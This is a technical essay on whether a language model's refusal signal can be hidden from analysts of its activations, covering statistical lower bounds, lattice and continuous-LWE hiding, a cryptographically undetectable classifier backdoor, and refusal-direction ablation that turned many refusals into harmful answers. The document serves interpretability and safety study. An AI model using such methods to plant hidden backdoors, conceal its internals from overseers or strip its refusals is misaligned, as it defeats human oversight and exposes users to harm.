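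Matched moments can even hide a shifted mean. In work on truncated Gaussians, Diakonikolas and colleagues start with a Gaussian with a nonzero mean and discard every point in a carefully chosen set of rectangles. The remaining points match many moments of a standard Gaussian, so SQ algorithms have difficulty recovering the original mean. A filter that discards some activations could in principle hide a difference in the same way.

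Another class of algorithms uses sum-of-squares programs, which replace products of the unknown coordinates of $v$ with variables and require them to satisfy conditions that a real direction would meet, such as the low-order moments of the data along $v$ being close to those of $A$. If the program has no solution, no such direction exists. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* proves that, given fewer than about $d^{(1-\epsilon)k/2}$ samples of pure Gaussian noise, the program cannot rule out a hidden direction, so it cannot distinguish noise from data that has one.

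This bound covers products of up to about $\sqrt{\log d/\log\log d}$ coordinates of $v$. The theorem concerns very large $d$, and at $d = 4{,}096$ that expression is only about 2. The bound is useful mainly because it extends the same growth rate to algorithms based on convex optimisation, which SQ bounds do not cover in general.

Dudeja and Hsu take a different approach by limiting memory. Their algorithms may do any computation they like with each sample, but can carry only $s$ bits from one sample to the next. If such an algorithm makes $T$ passes through $n$ samples, it fails when

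$$n\lambda^2\, T\, s \;\ll\; d^{\lceil (k+1)/2\rceil}.$$

For $k=4$ the right side is $d^3$, or 69 billion. Suppose an algorithm stores one vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, as a simple gradient search might. With the 10,000 prompts from example B, it would need about 80 passes, which is easy, so the memory bound rules out very little at this scale. This is only a rough calculation, because the theorem assumes that $\lambda$ is small relative to the dimension.

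### Prompt counts in 4,096 and 50 dimensions

The table gives $d^{k/2}$, the growth rate for fast methods. To allow for the size of the difference, divide each entry by $\lambda^2$.

| First moment that differs | 4,096 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 4,096 | 50 |
| Third | 262,144 | 354 |
| Fourth | 16.8 million | 2,500 |
| Fifth | 1.07 billion | 17,700 |
| Sixth | 68.7 billion | 125,000 |

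The first row equals $d$, so fast methods need no more samples than slow ones when the covariances differ. From the third moment onwards, each additional matched moment multiplies the number of samples needed by 64 in 4,096 dimensions and by about 7 in 50 dimensions.

Refusal studies often use 128 to 400 prompts per group. The 262,144 samples needed to find a difference in third moments are 655 to 2,048 times as many. For fourth moments, the ratio is at least 42,000. In example B, dividing by $\lambda^2$ raises the requirement from 16.8 million samples to about 25 million. FOBI's 50 million is twice that, so a better fast method could improve on it by a constant factor but would probably not change the scale. If the defender also reduced the difference in fourth moments to 0.1, the requirement would rise to 1.7 billion.

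If the effective dimension is 50 and the hidden direction lies within those 50 dimensions, the information limit for example B falls from 8,700 harmful prompts to about 100, though a real method could need several times as many. FOBI's estimate would still be mostly noise with fewer than about 7,600 prompts, and would need about 70,000 to come within 18° of $v$. An effective dimension of 50 is already more than three times the largest value that Reblitz-Richardson measured.

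Exhaustive search also becomes practical. In 50 dimensions, about one random direction in 5,000 has a cosine of at least 0.5 with $v$, so an analyst could start a local search from tens of thousands of random directions. The remaining obstacle would be the number of prompts, because with a few hundred, many wrong directions can look as non-Gaussian as the right one. Collecting several thousand more would be much easier than collecting 25 million.

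### Lattice methods for noise-free directions

Some fast algorithms fall outside these classes and beat the bounds. Suppose the coordinate $t = v^\top x$ takes only integer values, and take $d+1$ activations. Because there are more vectors than dimensions, some combination of them is zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d+1} c_i x_i = 0, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d+1} c_i t_i = 0 .$$

The analyst can compute the coefficients $c_i$ from the activations. These coefficients are irregular real numbers, so with high probability only one list of integers $t_i$, up to a common multiple, satisfies the second equation. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for short vectors in a regular grid of points called a lattice, can find that list quickly. Solving the equations $v^\top x_i = t_i$ then gives $v$.

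Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, used this idea for a hidden coordinate that is always 1 or −1. Earlier fast methods needed about $d^2$ samples, or 16.8 million at this width, while theirs needs 4,097. They also proved that $d-1$ samples are too few for exact recovery even when every sign is known, so the method's sample count is almost optimal.

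Example C has the required structure because its two values, 1/7 and −7, are both integer multiples of 1/7. With exact arithmetic, 4,097 activations from either group would be enough to find the hidden direction. A standard kernel test needs about 39 million per group just to detect that the groups differ.

However, Zadik and colleagues note that the method fails if the noise in the hidden coordinate shrinks only polynomially with the dimension. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) handles a wider range of discrete distributions and tolerates a little noise by using $2d$ samples. The extra samples add equations, so a wrong list of integers is less likely to fit by chance. The noise must still be exponentially small in $d$, and the rounding error of a 32-bit number, about one part in 17 million, is far larger than that.

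Example B is far outside this range, since its two clusters each have a standard deviation of 0.6. Lattice methods therefore pose little threat to a defence that leaves smooth differences. They matter here mainly for theory, because they show that a fast algorithm can succeed even when every SQ or sum-of-squares algorithm fails.

### How the bounds apply to real activations

The theorems assume a Gaussian background and an analyst who knows nothing about the direction. Neither assumption holds for a language model. Other non-Gaussian directions make an unlabelled search harder, but an analyst can also use the model's structure to decide where to look, and the lower bounds don't cover a search that does this. If the analyst can narrow the search to 50 dimensions, the last column of the table applies even if the activations have many more.

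*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) weakens the Gaussian assumption for some learning problems. It requires only that events very rare under a Gaussian are also rare in the data. The algorithm divides the space into regions so that, in the regions holding nearly all of the data, the low-order moments in most directions are close to those of a Gaussian.

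One of their settings resembles the search for refusal. The learner sees positive examples, which could be harmful prompts, and a separate sample from a Gaussian reference distribution. Suppose the positive region is an intersection of $K$ half-spaces, so a prompt is positive when it passes all $K$ linear thresholds. For a fixed degree of similarity to the Gaussian, the complexity of learning to error $\epsilon$ grows as $d^{O(\log(K/\epsilon))}$, and SQ lower bounds match this rate. Gaussian moment matching still determines the difficulty, even though the data need not be Gaussian. But the rate shows that a simple boundary limits how well a defender can hide the difference between positive examples and the reference distribution.

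### Hiding based on cryptography

Bounds for restricted classes of algorithms do not rule out that a new type of algorithm will succeed. A defence could offer a stronger guarantee if finding the direction were as hard as breaking a cryptographic system. *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) gives a construction of this kind. LWE stands for learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small errors and wrap around like the hours on a clock. Many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers rely on it.

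In the continuous version, $w$ is a secret unit vector and each sample consists of a Gaussian vector $y$ and the number

$$z = \gamma\, w^\top y + e \pmod 1 ,$$

where $e$ is Gaussian noise whose size depends on a parameter $\beta$. Taking the result modulo 1 keeps only its fractional part. If someone selects the samples with $z$ close to zero, the vectors $y$ lie in thin, evenly spaced layers perpendicular to $w$. Researchers call these layers Gaussian pancakes.

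The hardness proof requires $\gamma \ge 2\sqrt d$, or 128 in 4,096 dimensions. At $\gamma = 128$, the layers are about 0.02 standard deviations apart. With $\beta = 1/32$, they are thin enough that an analyst who knew $w$ could distinguish the layered activations from Gaussian ones with about 96% accuracy. Yet the two covariances differ by only about $10^{-22{,}350}$. The other low-order even moments are similarly close, and no realistic sample could reveal any of these differences. The odd moments match exactly because the layers are symmetric about zero.

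Bruna and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm for detecting these layers would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The link comes from the modulo operation. Suppose the task is to find the point $u$ of a lattice closest to a given vector $u+w$. Vectors $y$ from the matching dual lattice have integer inner products with $u$, so

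$$y^\top(u+w) = y^\top w \pmod 1 .$$

The left side can be computed without knowing $w$. Adding suitable noise then gives samples of the hidden-direction problem, with the unknown offset $w$ as the secret (up to its length). An algorithm that finds the secret would therefore also find the closest lattice point. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) gives a reduction from ordinary learning with errors and extends it to estimating mixtures of Gaussians.

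Suppose harmless activations were Gaussian and harmful ones followed the layers. If an efficient training method produced a probe noticeably better than chance on new prompts, the probe's accuracy would reveal whether the layers were present. Bruna and colleagues prove that detecting the layers is hard under their assumption, so under that assumption no efficient method can train such a probe. This holds for kernel methods and neural networks of any practical size, and for any number of prompts that an efficient algorithm could process.

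The guarantee no longer holds if the layers are too far apart or too thin. When $\gamma$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, an algorithm that examines the covariance can find the layers in time $e^{O(\gamma^2)}$. When there is no noise, LLL solves the problem quickly, as it does for other discrete directions. A model that used the layers to refuse would also need weights that distinguish values about 0.01 standard deviations apart, and an analyst with access to those weights would not have to rely on samples of activations.

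### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses continuous learning with errors to hide a backdoor in a classifier's weights. In the paper's scenario, a client pays an untrusted company to train the classifier. The company wants to be able to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly, without the client being able to detect the backdoor.

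Their classifier uses random Fourier features. It computes

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i} a_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i^\top x+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

where the $g_i$ are random Gaussian vectors, the $b_i$ are random shifts and training sets only the weights $a_i$. The dishonest company instead draws each $g_i$ from a layered distribution, so that its inner product with a secret key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to an input then moves every cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, and so does the classifier's answer.

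If the continuous learning-with-errors problem is hard, the client has no efficient way to detect the backdoor, even with access to every weight and all the training data, because telling the altered vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones requires solving that problem. The company only has to tamper with the random numbers, so it can run the prescribed training algorithm unchanged.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe this result as a proof of concept. It applies to networks with one layer of random features, and they leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the key can recover the key by subtraction and reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a similar construction, based on a different hardness assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

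The backdoor's key never appears in normal use, and the classifier does not have to recognise it because ordinary cosine features respond to it automatically. Refusal is different because a chat model has to respond to harmful requests every time it receives them. The construction therefore proves that public weights can hide a direction that controls a classifier's output, but it does not provide a way to hide a decision the model makes regularly.

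## What a model that still refuses must leave visible

If a chat model answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones, its activations for the two groups must differ at every layer. Its refusal rates therefore set a minimum distance between the two distributions of activations, whatever defence the developer has applied. For a reliable model, this minimum is close to the largest possible value. But it applies to the whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that a single direction, or even a small subspace, will reveal the difference.

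### From refusal rates to a distance between states

Fix one layer, and let $s$ be its whole state, meaning the activations at all prompt positions. The later layers compute the first token of the reply from $s$ alone. Let $\rho(s)$ be the probability that this token opens a refusal. If the model always picks its top-scoring token, $\rho(s)$ is 0 or 1, and if it samples, $\rho(s)$ can lie in between. With $f_1$ and $f_0$ as the distributions of $s$ for harmful and harmless prompts, the refusal rates are

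$$h=\int \rho(s)\,f_1(s)\,ds,\qquad b=\int \rho(s)\,f_0(s)\,ds .$$

Subtracting them gives

$$h-b=\int \rho(s)\,\big(f_1(s)-f_0(s)\big)\,ds\;\le\;\int_{f_1>f_0}\big(f_1(s)-f_0(s)\big)\,ds=\mathrm{TV}.$$

The inequality holds because $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, so the first integral is largest when $\rho$ is 1 wherever $f_1$ exceeds $f_0$ and 0 everywhere else. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Testing Unate Distributions* (2026) states that no algorithm, randomized or not, can increase the total variation distance between two distributions by processing samples from them.

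Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. The total variation distance between the two groups' states is then at least 0.97. With groups of equal size, the best classifier of whole states is right at least 98.5% of the time, because the rest of the model already classifies them with that accuracy.

This rules out some of the earlier examples as descriptions of the whole state. If the two groups were identical, as in example A, the refusal rates would be equal. If they differed only along one hidden direction, as in example B, the rates could differ by at most 12 percentage points. A model with rates of 98% and 1% would need roughly 230 independent coordinates that each follow example B. Examples C and D remain possible because their groups do not overlap.

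The same inequality applies between layers, so the distance can never grow with depth. If a defender removes the difference at layer 10, layer 12 can't recreate it. A large distance alone is unsurprising, because harmful and harmless prompts are different texts, and the distance at the input is 1 if no prompt belongs to both groups. If the model still refuses, the remaining layers must also be able to turn the difference into a different reply in one ordinary forward pass.

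A probe may still fail where the model succeeds. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) extends the inequality to decision-makers limited to certain rules, provided that any rule allowed after a processing step is also allowed when combined with that step. Linear probes do not meet this condition, because a nonlinear layer followed by a linear probe is a nonlinear rule. A linear probe can therefore be useless at one layer and accurate at the next, although the information available has not increased. The paper leaves limits on computing power to future work.

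### Which activations and which refusals the bound covers

The bound applies to the whole state of a layer, not to the activation at one token position. In the middle of the network, the last position could have exactly the same distribution for both groups, because a later attention step can still bring in the difference from earlier positions. Reblitz-Richardson found that attention brings in much of this difference in OLMo-3, and that many attention heads contribute. The ten most important heads accounted for 45% of the heads' specific contribution to the refusal signal, and reaching 80% took 67 heads.

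After the last attention step, the first generated token depends only on the activation at the last position, so the bound applies to that single activation. A defender who equalised moments at the last position of every layer would still have to leave a distance of at least 0.97 at the end of the network.

The bound also assumes that the first token determines whether the model refuses. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found this nearly true of Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech. All 300 refusals they checked began with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". But a score that compared the probabilities of typical refusal and compliance openers agreed with labels for the full reply in only 81% of 180 cases, some from altered models. Agreement was 97% when the score was far from zero.

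Such errors weaken the bound without removing it. If the opener and the full reply disagree for a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of harmful prompts and $\varepsilon_0$ of harmless ones, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\;\ge\; h-b-\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0 .$$

With 5% disagreement in each group, the minimum in the example falls from 0.97 to 0.87.

The first-token bound can be close to zero for a model that opens its refusals with neutral information, as Abu Shairah and colleagues trained models to do. It can also fail for models that reason before answering. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that portrayed a request as harmful, GPT-OSS-20B refused all seven harmless requests tested. When the inserted reasoning excused the request, the model complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests that it normally refused. The samples are small, but they show that the state at the end of the prompt had not fixed the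 outcome. For both kinds of model, the bound applies to the activations at all positions up to the token that determines whether the model refuses, including positions in the reply or the reasoning, where the difference may be visible in the text itself.

The rates also depend on the prompts. If a model refuses only half of a set of disguised harmful requests, the bound for that set is at most 0.5. A defence that makes refusal less reliable can therefore leave less of it visible.

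### A large difference that no small subspace contains

Let harmless activations follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, and let harmful ones be spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 10. Both groups have mean zero. The squared coordinates of a harmful activation always add up to 100, so by symmetry each has an average of 1, and both covariance matrices are the identity. All odd moments are zero. Along any unit vector $u$, the fourth moment of the harmful group is

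$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top x)^4\big]=\frac{3\times 100}{102}=2.94,$$

compared with 3 for the harmless group.

But length separates the groups almost perfectly. Every harmful activation has length exactly 10, while harmless activations have a mean length of 9.98 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Selecting lengths within 0.01 of 10 captures every harmful activation and about 1.1% of harmless ones. With unlimited precision, the total variation distance between the two groups is 1.

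To see why projections do not show this, divide a Gaussian vector by its own length and multiply by 10. The result is a random point on the sphere. In 100 dimensions the length varies by only about 7%, so this barely changes any one coordinate. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, prove that the distance between $k$ coordinates of the sphere and a $k$-dimensional Gaussian is less than

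$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k+2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the full dimension and the radius is $\sqrt n$. The table applies this to $n=100$.

| Dimensions the analyst keeps | Distance is below | Best accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152 | 50.8% |
| 10 | 0.062 | 53.1% |
| 50 | 0.31 | 65.4% |
| 90 | 0.72 | 85.9% |

Because both distributions are unchanged by rotation, these limits hold for every subspace of the given dimension, including one chosen with full knowledge of the groups. This is stronger than the general result in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (2011), which concerns random projections and allows exceptions. Examining one activation at a time doesn't help either, because a histogram of all the coordinates of a single point on the sphere also approaches a Gaussian, as *An Exponential Concentration Inequality for the Components of a Uniform Random Vector*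 (2025) notes.

The central subspace is therefore the whole 100-dimensional space. The fourth-moment matrices used by FOBI are 100 times the identity for harmful activations and 102 times the identity for harmless ones. Their ratio is the same in every direction, so comparing them does not single out any direction. An analyst who plotted activation lengths would see the difference between the two classes after a few prompts.

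Interventions can also mislead. Suppose a model refuses whenever the length of its activation is within 0.01 of 10. Deleting any one direction shortens most harmful activations enough to take them outside this band, and the refusal rate falls from 100% to about 34%. Every direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal, although none separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. With a wider band of 0.05, about 68% of the refusals would remain after the deletion, but the model would also refuse 5.6% of harmless prompts.

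It is unclear whether training would ever produce such an arrangement. Most current models also rescale each activation to a standard length before a layer uses it. If these 100 dimensions were the whole activation, rescaling would erase the difference, so they would have to be part of a wider activation whose other coordinates preserve the scale.

### What the choice of a token requires

A difference spread over 100 dimensions has to become more concentrated before the model can reply. The last layer rescales the activation and scores each possible token by a weighted sum of the resulting coordinates. If the model picks the higher-scoring of one refusal opener and one compliant opener, it refuses when the refusal score minus the compliant score is positive. That difference is also a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the choice depends on a threshold along one direction. The rescaling usually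 multiplies by a positive number, so it does not affect the choice.

If a defender has equalised the means and variances along this direction, let $X$ be the coordinate along it, standardised so that both groups have mean 0 and variance 1. Refusal occurs when $X$ exceeds some threshold $t$. If $t\ge 0$ and the model refuses 98% of harmful prompts, at most 2% of them have a negative $X$. The mean is zero, so $\mathbb{E}|X|$ is twice the average size of the negative part, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}|X|\le 2\sqrt{0.02}\approx 0.28$. Hölder's inequality then gives

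$$\mathbb{E}[X^4]\;\ge\;\frac{(\mathbb{E}[X^2])^3}{(\mathbb{E}|X|)^2}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{0.08}=12.5 .$$

If $t$ is negative, the same argument applies to the harmless group. Its refusal rate of 1% makes its fourth moment at least 25.

So at least one group must have a fourth moment of 12.5 or more along this direction, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Example C, with fourth moments of 48, shows the kind of rare, extreme values this implies. If the defender brought both fourth moments down to 3, at least 8.3% of one group would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so matching more moments would reduce reliability.

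The result is weaker for real models because they choose among many tokens. To refuse, a model has to score a refusal opener above every compliant opener, but on different harmless prompts the refusal opener may lose to different compliant ones. So no single comparison has to separate the groups this well.

### Why a separating subspace need not be causal

The refusal bound guarantees that some difference between the groups affects the reply, but an analyst may find one that doesn't. Zhang, Mai and Zou give an example of two coordinates that always have the same sign. If later layers used only the first, changing the second would not affect the reply.

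Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for the effect of a small change. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the model's token scores respond to changes in an activation. Moving the activation by a small vector $v$ changes the scores by about $Jv$. If $p$ is the vector of token probabilities and $r_c$ marks with a 1 the tokens that express a concept $c$, the concept's total probability changes by approximately

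$$\operatorname{Cov}_p(r_c,Jv)=\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\operatorname{Corr}_p(r_c,Jv),$$

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation are over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the model's output responds to movement along $v$. The second is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already nearly certain. The third measures whether the movement favours those tokens over others. Nothing in the formula depends on how well $v$ separates two groups of prompts.

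Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts, such as trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model (0.7% to 1.2% of the activation's width). They added mean-difference directions to activations from 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%. When the third factor was low, adding the direction could suppress the concept.

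They also trained probes restricted to 128 high-capacity directions. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while median steering scores rose by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model. So ordinary probes had relied partly on directions that hardly affect the output.

The high-capacity directions changed with the context, so these figures do not describe one fixed causal subspace. For the same concept, the most effective directions in two contexts usually had a cosine similarity below 0.2. Refusal may vary less with context, since Arditi and colleagues changed refusal across many prompts with a single direction per model.

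Foo and Lee converted 588 harmful prompts to speech and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject. At layers 8, 14, 16 and 20 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the mean difference ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one at least 99.7% of the time. But suppressing it lowered the first-token refusal score by only 0.10 at layer 8, compared with 7.10 at layer 16.

The harmless prompts in this comparison came from templates, so part of the difference could reflect wording. With naturally written harmless prompts, the effect was 0.03 at layer 8 and 1.79 at layer 16, a similar ratio but much smaller values. When Foo and Lee suppressed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the score fell by 6.01. Later layers may repair a change made at a single early layer, though layer 15 also has a large effect on its own. A weak effect at one layer therefore does not prove that the information there is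 unused.

Changing the first-token score does not always change the reply either. Suppressing the direction lowered the score by 5.6 to 7.7 in four audio models. It turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA.

Several directions can separate the same groups equally well, which makes it harder to pick the causal one. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A linear probe separated them perfectly on held-out questions from layer 5 onwards. Two other directions, one from the difference in means and one from the model's output weights, also separated them almost perfectly, but the cosine between these two directions was only 0.11.

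Neither the direction from the output weights nor the mean difference pointed towards refusal, which in this case meant declining to answer about something that does not exist. Their cosines with the refusal direction were 0.12 and −0.06 respectively. Moving activations along the mean difference made the model invent more answers. The refusal direction changed behaviour, but it was a weak detector of invented things, ranking them above real ones only about 70% of the time.

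For output format, by contrast, a single direction distinguished plain JSON from JSON inside a code block, and adding it removed the code block every time. But a direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to this one. Galeone and colleagues therefore warn against using the angle between two directions to predict whether an intervention will work. Kazei found a compatible result for refusals caused by missing knowledge. A probe refitted before the model's final rescaling step was just as accurate but had half the causal effect.

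### Access to samples and access to weights

Sample-size bounds apply to an analyst who has only activations and labels. They do not protect a model whose weights are public, because the analyst can also examine the computation that turns the hidden difference into a refusal. For example, Shafran and Geva's capacity measure uses the model's derivatives without needing to compare harmful with harmless prompts, so it does not become less informative when a defender equalises the moments of the two groups.

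Refusal may be hard to analyze even with access to the weights, because the relevant computation may be spread over many layers and heads, and the directions that matter may change from prompt to prompt. But unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor, refusal needs no secret key, so an analyst can trigger it at will and observe every intermediate step.
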